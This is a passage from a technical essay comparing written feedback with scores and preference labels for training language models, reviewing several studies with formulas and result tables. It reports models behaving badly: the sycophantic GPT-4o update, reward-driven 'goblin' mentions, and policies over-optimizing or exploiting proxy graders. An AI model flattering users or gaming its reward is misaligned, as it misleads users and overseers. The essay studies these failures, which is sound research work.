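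OpenAI then released the update, which had good test results, despite a few subjective reports against it. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

More ratings of the same kind would not have helped. They would have measured users' preference for flattery more precisely, and training would still have magnified it. Asking users a month later whether the advice had been good might have helped. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the rollback, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and says it plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction could still be recorded as a single number, so scalar feedback can in principle show this error, even though ratings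 given in the moment do not.

The testers' reports differed from the ratings in scope. They were based on long experience with the model's behaviour, while the ratings mostly concerned single responses. Putting the feedback in writing added little, since "slightly off" conveys hardly more than a thumbs-down. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from the episode how reliable such reports are. The company has still committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

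### Faults in one component

In a system with several modules, the fault may be in one that graders never see. Suppose the search assistant copies a question into the search box, gets poor results, and writes two answers from them. The bad search makes both answers worse, so its effect cancels out in the comparison, like any other shared fault. Labels on such pairs can't improve the search, no matter how many graders provide.

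If the assistant runs a separate search for each answer, the labels do contain information about the queries, but the signal is weak. Suppose a keyword query raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 60%, and graders always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one but choose at random when both are correct or both are wrong. The answer based on the keyword query then wins 65% of the time, and by the earlier formula it takes about 43 pairs to distinguish this from chance. If the better query raises the chance of a correct answer only from 50% to 55%, its answer wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,540 pairs. In tasks with many steps, the signal about each step is even weaker.

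A comment that attributes the error to the search module avoids this problem, as long as the user who wrote it saw the search query. Users of BlenderBot 2 could comment on queries as well as answers, so Yuan and colleagues could sort the complaints by module. A user who sees only a wrong answer can describe what is wrong with it but has to guess the cause.

Changes to training can interact in the same way as modules. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Comparing the old model with the finished update measures the combined effect of the changes but doesn't show which one was responsible. Three changes give eight possible versions to compare, and ten give 1,024.

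Comparisons can still help locate the cause of a fault once someone has identified it. When mentions of goblins became more frequent in GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that a user-selectable "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then took pairs of outputs for the same task, one with creature words and one without, and checked how each reward signal scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. As goblin mentions became more common in responses with the Nerdy prompt, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it.

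### Qualities that people recognize but can't describe

Written feedback also misses some errors, because people can't write down what they can't put into words. OpenAI says that its testers' "vibe checks" rest partly on judgement and taste. A developer can't turn a comment like "slightly off" into a criterion, and the comment gives a language model little guidance for improving a response. But the same testers could have compared responses from the old and new versions, and a reward model might have learned from their choices what they disliked. The dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues named left out most of the differences between such responses, so many preferences could depend on differences that have no name.

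Labels that convey an unspoken preference don't show who holds it. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers to open-ended requests, and the judges often disagreed. Reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that divided people, even when the responses were of similar quality overall. A single reward averages over these differences in taste. If half the graders like a dry style and half dislike it, the average reward for dryness is close to zero, even if every grader is sure of their choice.

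### Naming a fault doesn't correct it

A written statement can identify a fault that no comparison shows and still fail to correct it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When the prompt told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

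They then tried different prompts on five tasks in which the answers should follow a given distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured error as the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target.

| Prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| The same, naming the model's bias | 0.52 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
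| Request to describe the whole distribution at once | 0.03 |

The model could state the right distribution almost perfectly but didn't follow it when giving one answer at a time. In context distillation, the student would learn this failure from the teacher. A developer might do better to ask the model for the distribution, sample answers from that distribution with an ordinary random number generator, and train on those answers.

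Instructions work better for metaphors. In one prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues told models to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Among the responses that a language model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

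OpenAI had a similar problem with its models mentioning goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered those mentions out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the goblin mentions returned. For Codex, its coding tool, the company resorted to an instruction in the prompt.

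OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. But the pre-release evaluations didn't check for sycophancy, and the new reward based on users' ratings probably encouraged it.

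## Whether words add anything once a score is given

Anyone who comments on a response can usually also score it with little extra effort. A developer who already has scores needs to know whether comments are worth collecting too. The direct test is to train one policy on scores and another on the same scores plus comments. Two early experiments with written feedback didn't run this test, though the second compared comments with preference labels.

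### Comments and preference labels on the same summaries

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts produced by InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. InstructGPT then wrote 20 refinements of each summary. For each summary, the researchers kept the refinement whose embedding was closest to the comment's, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 results. Judges preferred the new model's summaries to those written by the posts' authors 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. For GPT-3 fine-tuned on the original summaries, the figure was 44%. With only 100 test posts, chance could explain that difference.

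The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), was much larger and included preference labels. For each of 5,000 posts, a hired annotator chose between two summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A language model wrote five refinements from each comment and picked the one that best followed it.

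| Method | Preferred to a human summary |
|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the original model's summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements | 31.3% |
| The same, choosing the best of 64 summaries with a reward model | 50.8% |

These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier 51%, because the annotators wrote better summaries than the Reddit users had.

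The reward model in the last row learned from the preference labels. When it chose the best of 64 summaries from the original model, its choices beat the summaries from every fine-tuned model in the table that wrote only one. Some of that advantage may come from having 64 summaries of each post to choose from, rather than from the labels. The experiment shows more clearly that the two kinds of feedback work well together, since the combination beat either alone.

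It also gives a first estimate of how much written comments help. Judges preferred refinements to the original summaries 59.4% of the time when the model rewrote them without a comment, and 63.9% of the time with one. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain in overall quality is uncertain. The comments had a much clearer effect on the faults they described, which the model fixed in 30.8% of summaries without seeing the comment and 49.6% after seeing it. Judges may also have favored longer refinements. Picking the longest refinement beat a random pick 65% of the time, while asking the language model which refinement followed the comment beat a random pick only 56% of the time.

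### Training a grader on written reasons

Comments can also improve the grader instead of the responses. A reward model that has learned the reasons for a score may take longer to be over-optimized. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on tasks where an expert can grade outputs well but doesn't have time to grade as many as reinforcement learning needs. A cheaper proxy reward model grades the outputs during training, and the expert only teaches the proxy.

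A strong language model served as the expert in each of two settings. In one, Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for a proposed alignment research project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The proxy started as a copy of the model being trained. The expert and the proxy each wrote a critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100.

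The policy trains against the proxy's scores until the expert's scores stop rising, the point of over-optimization. Training then pauses while the expert grades new outputs and the proxy learns from those grades. The policy then resumes training, and the cycle repeats. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the proxy, they simplified the schedule by updating the proxy at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 training steps.

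They measure success as the share of a performance gap that training recovers:

recovered share = (S − S_start) / (S_expert − S_start)

Here S is the average expert score after training with the proxy, and S_start is the average before training. S_expert is the average after training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 grades. Direct training raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 80% of the gap for stories means gaining about 31 points.

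| What the proxy learned from | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions, without any grades | 8% | 39% |
| Full written grades, smaller sets | About 80% | 100% |
| Full written grades, largest set | 100% | 100% |
| Written feedback without scores | About 80% | – |
| Scores without written feedback | Over-optimized within 200 steps | – |

For stories, the smallest set of full grades was about a twentieth the size of the set used in direct training, and the largest was about a third. For research plans, the proxy recovered the whole gap with about a tenth as many grades.

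For the comparison with scores alone, shown in the last row, Ye and Benton gave a copy of the proxy a new output layer that predicts the expert's score directly, and trained it on as many grades as in the largest run. The policy over-optimized against this proxy within 200 steps of every update, whereas the proxy that learned from full grades held up for the 800 steps between updates. Each update restored the score-only proxy's agreement with the expert, but the agreement then collapsed again. Too little information in each score is unlikely to be the cause, because a score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, far more than a preference label, although the expert's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points.

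This is good evidence that training on written grades makes a proxy more robust, but the reason is unclear. The expert's words may have taught the proxy what to look for, or the proxy may have benefited from writing a critique before giving its score, which the score-only version never did. The result for the policy trained with yes-or-no principles is ambiguous in the same way, because its reward model also reasoned in writing.

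The run without scores helps a little to separate the two reasons. The proxy read the expert's critique of a story, wrote its own critique and score, and was then trained to reproduce both without seeing the expert's critique. It did as well as a proxy trained on the same number of full grades, so the expert's critiques were enough without the scores. Fully separating the two reasons would require a proxy that writes critiques but learns only from the expert's scores, for example by reinforcing critiques that end in a score close to the expert's.

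When the expert gives feedback also matters. Ye and Benton used the proxy from each round to train a new policy from scratch. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had been exposed only to stories by the untrained policy, did not.

A rough formula explains why. In a small training step, the probability of each output changes in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, A_proxy. The expert's average score R_expert then changes by about

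η · average of [ R_expert(x, y) · A_proxy(x, y) ]

where η is the step size and the average runs over the policy's current outputs. The expert's score should rise as long as the proxy tends to favour outputs that the expert also favours. But training changes the outputs, and a proxy that ranks early stories well may rank later ones badly. In practice the formula was too optimistic, and often predicted a rise while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that some faults, such as incoherence or excessive length, cause sudden drops that small-step reasoning misses.

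Claude Opus both taught the proxy and judged the outcome, so the 100% figures mean only that it judged the results to be as good as those of direct training. Direct training eventually made the outputs repetitive, and Ye and Benton chose by hand when to stop it. They ran each method only once or twice.

### Turning critiques into better first attempts

A critique can also help the policy directly by showing it how to revise a failed answer. But users won't usually supply one, so the policy must learn to give the better answer the first time. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to train the policy to do this while keeping the ordinary reward.

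In self-distillation, the policy answers a prompt x₀ with y₀, a critic writes a critique, and the policy reads all of this and writes a revised answer y₁. Training then changes the probability of y₁ given only the original prompt:

update = A(y₁) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀), where A(y₁) = R(y₁) − b

This method adds a reward to context distillation. The reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a baseline. If A is positive, the policy becomes more likely to give the revised answer immediately.

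The choice of baseline turns out to be important. GRPO would suggest the average reward of the revised answers. If a revised answer is correct with probability p, all N revised answers in a group get the same reward with probability

p^N + (1 − p)^N

and every advantage in the group is then zero. With groups of eight, this happens 66% of the time at p = 0.95 and 92% of the time at p = 0.99. So the better the critiques work, the less the policy learns from them.

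Song and colleagues instead measure advantage against the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of the search assistant's eight queries find a useful page, and all eight revised queries do so after it reads the comment about keywords. Each revised query then has an advantage of +0.75 over the first attempts' average of 0.25, whereas its advantage over the revised queries' average of 1 would be zero. Learning stops only when every query in both rounds succeeds or every query in both rounds fails.

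There is one more complication. The revised answers come from a policy that has read the critique, written π(y | x₁), while the goal is to improve the policy that hasn't. Weighting each answer by π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁) corrects for this exactly, because

Σ π(y | x₁) · [π(y | x₀) / π(y | x₁)] · R(y) = Σ π(y | x₀) · R(y)

and the right-hand side is the average reward of first attempts. But the weight for a whole answer is a product over its tokens. If the ratio is 0.99 at each of 500 tokens, the weight is 0.007, and if it is 1.01, the weight is 145. A few answers would dominate every update. Song and colleagues got better results by dropping the weights and accepting the bias. Imitating only the correct revisions, which is close to Scheurer's method, did worse than self-distillation because it learned nothing from revisions that failed.

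Song and colleagues' other method, feedback prediction, also trains the policy to predict the critique, using the auxiliary loss that Yuan and colleagues describe. It helps most when success is rare. If the policy solves a fraction ε of problems, it takes about 1/ε attempts to estimate even the direction of a reward-based update. Llama solved 0.1% of one kind of puzzle before training, so this would take about 1,000 attempts, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique. Song and colleagues prove, for a simplified model early in training, that predicting critiques changes weights that the reward hardly affects, but they don't prove that these changes raise the reward.

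The policy was Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of problems that it solved at the first attempt, without feedback.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
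| MATH500, first training set | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, second training set | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. In Shortest Path, it has to find a route through a grid, and in Binary Matrix, the distance from each cell to the nearest zero. MATH500 consists of competition problems.

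The gains on the first two puzzles are far too large to be chance. On Binary Matrix, reinforcement learning on both attempts did almost as well as the new methods, so the critiques helped there even without a special method for learning from them. Mathematics scores improved much less, by 2 to 8 points over ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, the best gain was 3 points, or less than one problem. In creative writing, where a language model scored stories out of 10, GRPO reached 6.8, self-distillation 8.8 and feedback prediction 8.4.

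To test whether the explanation mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the policy's answer was correct. Self-distillation then did considerably worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The test is close to ideal because both versions had the same rewards and a second attempt, and only the content of the feedback differed.

### Whether the critic needs to know more than the policy

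The critic in that experiment was Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters as the policy. Its critiques sometimes revealed the answer. In one Shortest Path example, the policy answered that no route existed, and the critique listed every cell on a valid route. The policy only had to convert the cells into moves. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the larger model's ability to solve the puzzles. A trainer could also pass on that ability by showing the policy the larger model's solutions.

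A revision can also reach the right answer without sound reasoning. In one Knights and Knaves example, the revision's thirteen reasoning steps suggest a truth table and a search for contradictions but include neither, yet it names the liars correctly. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, self-distillation would teach the policy to imitate those steps.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, give better evidence on the critic's role. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on rewards alone, after which it still failed all four attempts at 29% of the training questions. They then asked it to revise its failed answers after receiving one of three kinds of feedback. They also built Critique-GRPO, a training method that uses such feedback whenever every attempt at a question fails.

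GRPO alone provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. If eight attempts fail and one revision succeeds, adding the revision raises the group's average reward to 0.11. The revision then gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failed attempt gets −0.11, because Zhang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation. The last two columns give average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

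| Feedback on a failed attempt | Stubborn failures solved by revising | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward only | – | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| "Incorrect" and the right answer | 6.9% | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Giving the model the right answer helped it revise no more than the word "incorrect" did, while a step-by-step critique helped with most of the questions it kept getting wrong. This is strong evidence that explanations contain information useful for revision that a score or an answer lacks. The effect on the trained policies was more modest. About two fifths of the improvement over rewards alone appeared when the feedback was just "incorrect", which gives the model another try but no information beyond the reward.

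The critiques are only one part of the method. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding one random revision from a step-by-step critique to each group raised the average by only 0.6 points. Giving priority to correct revisions added 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from increasing the weight on revision tokens to which the policy had assigned low probability. This step needs revisions, so the critiques contribute to it, but the gain depends heavily on how training uses them.

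Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B write its own critiques. It reached 68.1, almost the same as with critiques from GPT-4o, so at least one capable policy doesn't need a larger critic. Its own critiques can't have added knowledge that the policy lacked. They must have helped it use knowledge it already had on questions where its first attempts had failed. Llama-3.1-8B is a weaker model and might not benefit from its own critiques in this way.

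Two small tests account for much of the improvement. With GPT-4o's critiques, Qwen3-8B gained 10 points over ordinary GRPO on AMC 2023 and 13 points on AIME 2024, or four more correct answers on each. These eight answers account for about 2.9 of the 4.5 points its average gained. Zhang and colleagues report that their differences are statistically significant, but each question in these tests counts far more toward the average than a question in a larger test.

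In their experiments, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on correct revisions, an approach similar to Scheurer's early method, gave an average of 35.2, compared with 41.2 for ordinary GRPO with rewards alone. Critiques helped in these reasoning tasks when added to reinforcement learning, but they were a poor replacement for it.

### Why an explanation can shorten the search

Zhang and colleagues justify critiques with a theory from *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, a 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues. Suppose a solution has L steps, each step has S options, and only one sequence of options is right. A learner who is told only whether the whole sequence is right may have to try all S^L sequences. If a critique points to the first wrong step, the learner can fix the steps one at a time and needs at most about S × L attempts. If the critique also gives the right option, about L attempts are enough.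 For six steps with ten options each, this works out to 1,000,000, 60 and 6 attempts.

The theory measures the difficulty of learning with the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly how long a learner can keep finding actions whose reward it can't predict from past feedback. This dimension gets smaller as comments reveal more about the rewards of other actions. The comment "incorrect" doesn't improve the worst case, because it only repeats the reward.

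The lock is an extreme case, because a trained policy doesn't try options at random and most problems have more than one good solution. The critic must also find the real error, and on the questions that Qwen2.5-7B kept failing, only 60% of the step-by-step critiques were valid. The theory makes it plausible that explanations save a lot of search when success is rare and steps depend on one another. That fits the large gains on logic puzzles, but the theory doesn't predict how large the gains will be in mathematics or writing.

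### Learning from comments without maximizing a score

All the methods so far maximize a reward. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unnecessary. They point out that the comments "redundant but correct" and "compact but with many typos" might both be given a score of 0.8, although they describe different responses.

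Their feedback-conditional policy learns to produce a response given the prompt and the comment that the response received. The comment comes first in the input, and the loss is

−log π(y | x, c)

Every response is useful for training, including bad ones, because the policy learns which responses go with which comments. At test time, the user puts praise such as "correct and clear" in the input, and the policy produces the kind of response that tends to receive it.

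By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy for a favourable comment c⁺ is

π*(y | x, c⁺) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(c⁺ | x, y)

where p(c⁺ | x, y) is the chance that response y receives that comment. Say the search assistant writes keyword queries 30% of the time and copies the question otherwise. If 60% of keyword queries and 5% of copied questions earn the comment "good search", then asking for that comment gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for keywords and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for copying. After dividing by their sum, keyword queries make up 84% of the total.

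The formula also shows that the method is closer to reward maximization than it first appears. The formula is the optimal policy π_ref · exp(r/β) from ordinary reinforcement learning, with β = 1 and the reward r = log p(c⁺ | x, y). Luo and colleagues avoid calculating this reward, but they still train the policy toward the optimum it defines.

One experiment compared training Qwen2.5-7B on comments from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with training it by GRPO on GPT-5-nano's scores. The first round of training on comments raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%. The researchers then asked the trained model for responses that would earn praise, collected new comments on those responses, and trained on them. Repeating this raised accuracy to 38.7%, against 38.4% for GRPO. On general reasoning, training on comments reached 47.8%, about the same as the best score-based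 alternative at 47.5%.

Comments and scores did equally well here, but comments didn't replace scores entirely. Luo and colleagues still used scores to decide which comments counted as praise, and they chose the initial training responses so that each question had one correct and one incorrect answer.

The policy did learn to respond to the content of the comments. When the input contained thorough criticism instead of praise, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 68.5% to 17.1%. When the input mentioned superfluous code, 74% of responses contained code. A developer can therefore steer the policy by changing the comment instead of retraining, much as they can switch the yes-or-no reward model to another principle.

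Late in training, GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's responses higher scores than those of the feedback-conditional policy, although both policies were equally accurate. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that GRPO had started to exploit the scorer. They may be right, but any exploitation hadn't yet reduced GRPO's accuracy. A policy trained on written feedback can also pursue one quality too far. When the praise included words such as "concise", responses got shorter, the shorter responses earned more praise for being concise, and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length.

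### General text in prompts and specific text in weights

In nearly all of this evidence, the critic, expert or annotator wrote about a single response, whether a summary, story or solution. Two kinds of text in these experiments have a wider scope. The proxy applies a rubric to every story, and the policy receives a prompt before every task.

To write each rubric, the expert model received ten outputs with its own grades and the proxy's, and wrote grading instructions meant to make the two sets of grades agree. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics this way for stories and ten for research plans. They measured how well the proxy agreed with the expert with each rubric, and averaged the proxy's scores under the best three. They also tried showing the proxy graded examples instead, and writing separate rubrics or choosing separate examples for each task. All of this text went into the proxy's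 prompt, and the proxy's weights stayed the same.

| Text in the proxy's prompt | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| One rubric for all tasks | 35% | About 35% |
| The same graded examples for all tasks | Little benefit | Little benefit |
| A rubric for each task | Little benefit | No benefit |
| Graded examples for each task | About 35% | No benefit |

On stories, one rubric recovered far more of the gap than the expert's grading instructions alone, which recovered 8%. It also used about one-fiftieth as many grades as direct training, and most of those went to choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimization. Almost all of the benefit came before the first update. Later rubrics couldn't restore the proxy's agreement with the expert, and the proxy soon gave nearly every story a high score. On research plans, Haiku recovered 39% of the gap with the grading instructions alone,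 and the rubric did not improve on that.

Fine-tuning on written grades recovered 80 to 100% of the gap, but this doesn't show that general criteria are less useful than detailed feedback on each response, because the two methods differ in more than scope. The rubric was in the proxy's prompt, while the grades changed its weights. Each rubric also summarized only ten graded outputs, while fine-tuning used thousands. Among the prompted versions, scope had no consistent effect. A shared rubric did better than task-specific rubrics, but shared examples did worse than task-specific ones, and the task-specific versions were made without the search for the best prompts. A fairer test would have the proxy grade thousands of stories with a rubric in its prompt, then use context distillation to train those grades into its weights.

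General text can also go in the policy's own prompt. In Agrawal and colleagues' method, GEPA, a language model reflects on written feedback and repeatedly rewrites the task prompt. They claim in their paper's title that this can outperform reinforcement learning. It also takes less compute, because the weights don't change. Ye and Benton tried this with budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert grades. It recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for research plans, less than Haiku gained by training against a proxy given no grades.

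Song and colleagues tested a related method, Feedback Descent, which improves text through repeated comparisons and also leaves the weights unchanged. On Knights and Knaves it solved 5.5% of puzzles, about the same as the untrained model, and on MATH500 it reached about 42%, up from 37.6%. On stories it scored 8.3 out of 10, well above GRPO's 6.8 and close to feedback prediction's 8.4. Llama could evidently write better stories with the right guidance, but its weights had to change for it to solve the puzzles. Prompt rewriting failed on Qwen's stories, which doesn't fit this pattern, so the kind of task is only part of the explanation.

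## Feedback on behaviour that takes many steps

Most of the experiments so far concern feedback on a single answer. An agent, a language model that uses tools and reacts to the results, may act dozens of times before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to fix a daily sales report that counts some orders on the wrong day. The agent takes 20 steps:

- **Steps 1–3.** It reads the report's code and tests.
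- **Step 4.** It assumes that the database stores order times in local time. The schema file, which it hasn't opened, specifies UTC.
- **Steps 5–12.** It rewrites the report on that assumption. It misspells a variable name at step 9 and corrects it at step 10.
- **Steps 13–19.** It runs the tests, and two fail. It tries to fix them by changing how the report rounds times.
- **Step 20.** It submits the code, which fails the shop's own tests.

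Working out which step caused a failure is a credit assignment problem. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, describes this as attributing a task's final result to each decision along the way.

### Four signals about the same failure

A final pass or fail gives one number for all 20 steps. If two of eight attempts at the task succeed, GRPO gives every step of each failed attempt the same advantage, −0.58. Training on a failed attempt therefore discourages reading the tests at step 2 as strongly as making the assumption at step 4. If all eight attempts include reading the tests, the positive and negative advantages for that step cancel, while training continues to discourage the assumption. This process is slow because singling out one step in 20 takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, and a pass or fail provides at most one bit.

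A preference between two whole trajectories can narrow the search. With a_t for the action at step t and h_t for everything before it, DPO's implied reward for a trajectory is a sum over its steps:

β Σ log[ π(a_t | h_t) / π_ref(a_t | h_t) ]

Suppose a second attempt starts with the same three steps, opens the schema at step 4 and succeeds. The terms for the first three steps are the same in both attempts and cancel, so the preference label affects only the steps from step 4 onwards. If the attempts differ from the start, the label applies to every step. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, a preference label can also rank two failed attempts.

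A score for each step can locate the mistake. Let V_t be the agent's chance of success after step t, and score each step by V_t − V_{t−1}. If the chance falls from 45% to 10% at step 4, that step scores −0.35. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses such scores and takes the lowest-scoring step as the cause of a failure. Measuring the scores directly requires many runs. Running the agent 16 times from each of the 20 states takes 320 runs, and each estimated chance of success has a standard error of up to 12.5 points. A trained critic can estimate the scores with less compute, but a score of −0.35 doesn't show what was wrong with the step.

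A written critique can show where an error occurred, what caused it and how to fix it: "At step 4 you assumed local time without checking. The schema specifies UTC, so open it before you change the code." Such a critique is far more useful than the other signals if the critic is right.

### Judging whole conversations

Graders could label individual steps, but they often can't tell whether a step is good until they see what follows. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that has too little information to answer well. Answering directly is usually right, but in this case asking the user a question might be better. A grader can't know that without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it.

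Lang and colleagues therefore collect preferences between whole conversations. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), has the policy hold two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which is better. A response y to the conversation so far, x, gets a value Q(x, y). This is the probability that the conversation it leads to will beat one from the current policy, less a KL penalty. The next policy is

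π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1 − αη) · exp(η Q(x, y))

where α sets the strength of the penalty and η the step size. Q passes the judgement of the whole conversation back to each turn.

In the main test, one small model played a teacher and another a student, and Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, chose the better of two lessons. Some policies learned from comparisons of whole lessons and others from comparisons of single turns. When both used the same kind of reward model, the policy trained on whole lessons beat the single-turn policy in 54.8% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82.0% at 3 billion. The best version of MTPO beat the same single-turn policies in 72.3% and 95.1% of comparisons, but it also used a different algorithm.

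The difference between 54.8% and 82.0% is a fairly clean measure of the effect of scope, because both policies learned from preference labels. In another baseline, the grader compared two responses at one turn after seeing both played out to the end, but the resulting policy did no better than one trained on judgements of the turn alone. Lang and colleagues suggest that these comparisons become wrong as the policy changes, because they reflect how the old policy would have continued.

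Preferences between whole conversations can work nearly as well as a numerical reward. In a task where the policy sells cars and its reward depends on the price, training directly on the reward reached 58.4, while MTPO reached 57.1 from labels showing only which of two conversations earned more. Language models supplied the preferences in these experiments, so the results reveal little about how well people can compare long conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists later methods that adapt DPO to whole trajectories.

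### Rewards that look ahead

A trainer can also widen the scope of a numerical reward. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that rewarding each response by itself makes models passive. Asked to help with an article, such a model writes a conclusion immediately when it should first ask about the tone. Their reward for a response m is

average over simulated futures of R(conversation so far + m + future)

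A language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward combines success at the task with a rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, learns to give responses that lead to conversations with a high reward.

| | Document similarity to target | Code passing tests | Maths accuracy | Interactivity in documents |
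|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Trained with look-ahead rewards (online DPO) | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The gains in task success are modest. If the maths test used all 200 of the sampled problems, the trained model solved eight more than the prompted one, a difference that could be due to chance. Interactivity rose much more, but training rewarded engagement directly. A study with 201 people is more persuasive, because they wrote documents with an anonymous assistant and had no part in the training reward. Their satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and they spent 10.4% less time.

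In an ablation to isolate the effect of scope, Wu and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train policies with no look-ahead and with look-ahead of one, two or three turns. On document editing, looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction. A single-turn reward therefore misses something important even when it measures the right qualities. But the simulated future turns are only as realistic as the simulated user. If that user always answers questions patiently, the policy may learn to ask too many.

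### Training an agent to explain its mistakes

Neither experiment used written feedback. Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, adds it at the level of single actions. The method has four stages:

1. The policy, here called the student, attempts each training task 16 times.
2. An expert model reviews every action. It also sees the reference solution, the grading criteria and the simulated user's hidden instructions, which the student never sees.
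3. For each wrong action, the expert writes a sentence on what was wrong and the action the student should have taken.
4. The student trains on its correct actions and on the expert's explanations and corrections.

For a correct action, the loss is −0.1 log π(a_t | h_t), which preserves what the student already does well. For a wrong action it is

−log π(c_t, ã_t | h_t, a_t, ρ)

where c_t is the critique, ã_t is the corrected action, and ρ is a fixed message stating that the last action was wrong. In the sales example, the student would see steps 1–4 and this message, and learn to write: "I assumed local time without opening the schema. Instead: open schema.sql." The expert also marks whether each step matters to the outcome, because otherwise it flagged too many. The misspelling at step 9, which the student soon fixed, should therefore drop out.

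Zeng and colleagues tested CAFT on the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, where an agent serves customers and must obey company rules, and on WebShop, where the agent must buy a product that fits a request. The expert was always Gemma 4 31B. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks completed. The last row is a simple average.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Corrected action, mistake removed | Corrected action, mistake in view | Critique only | Critique and corrected action |
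|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ²-Bench | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
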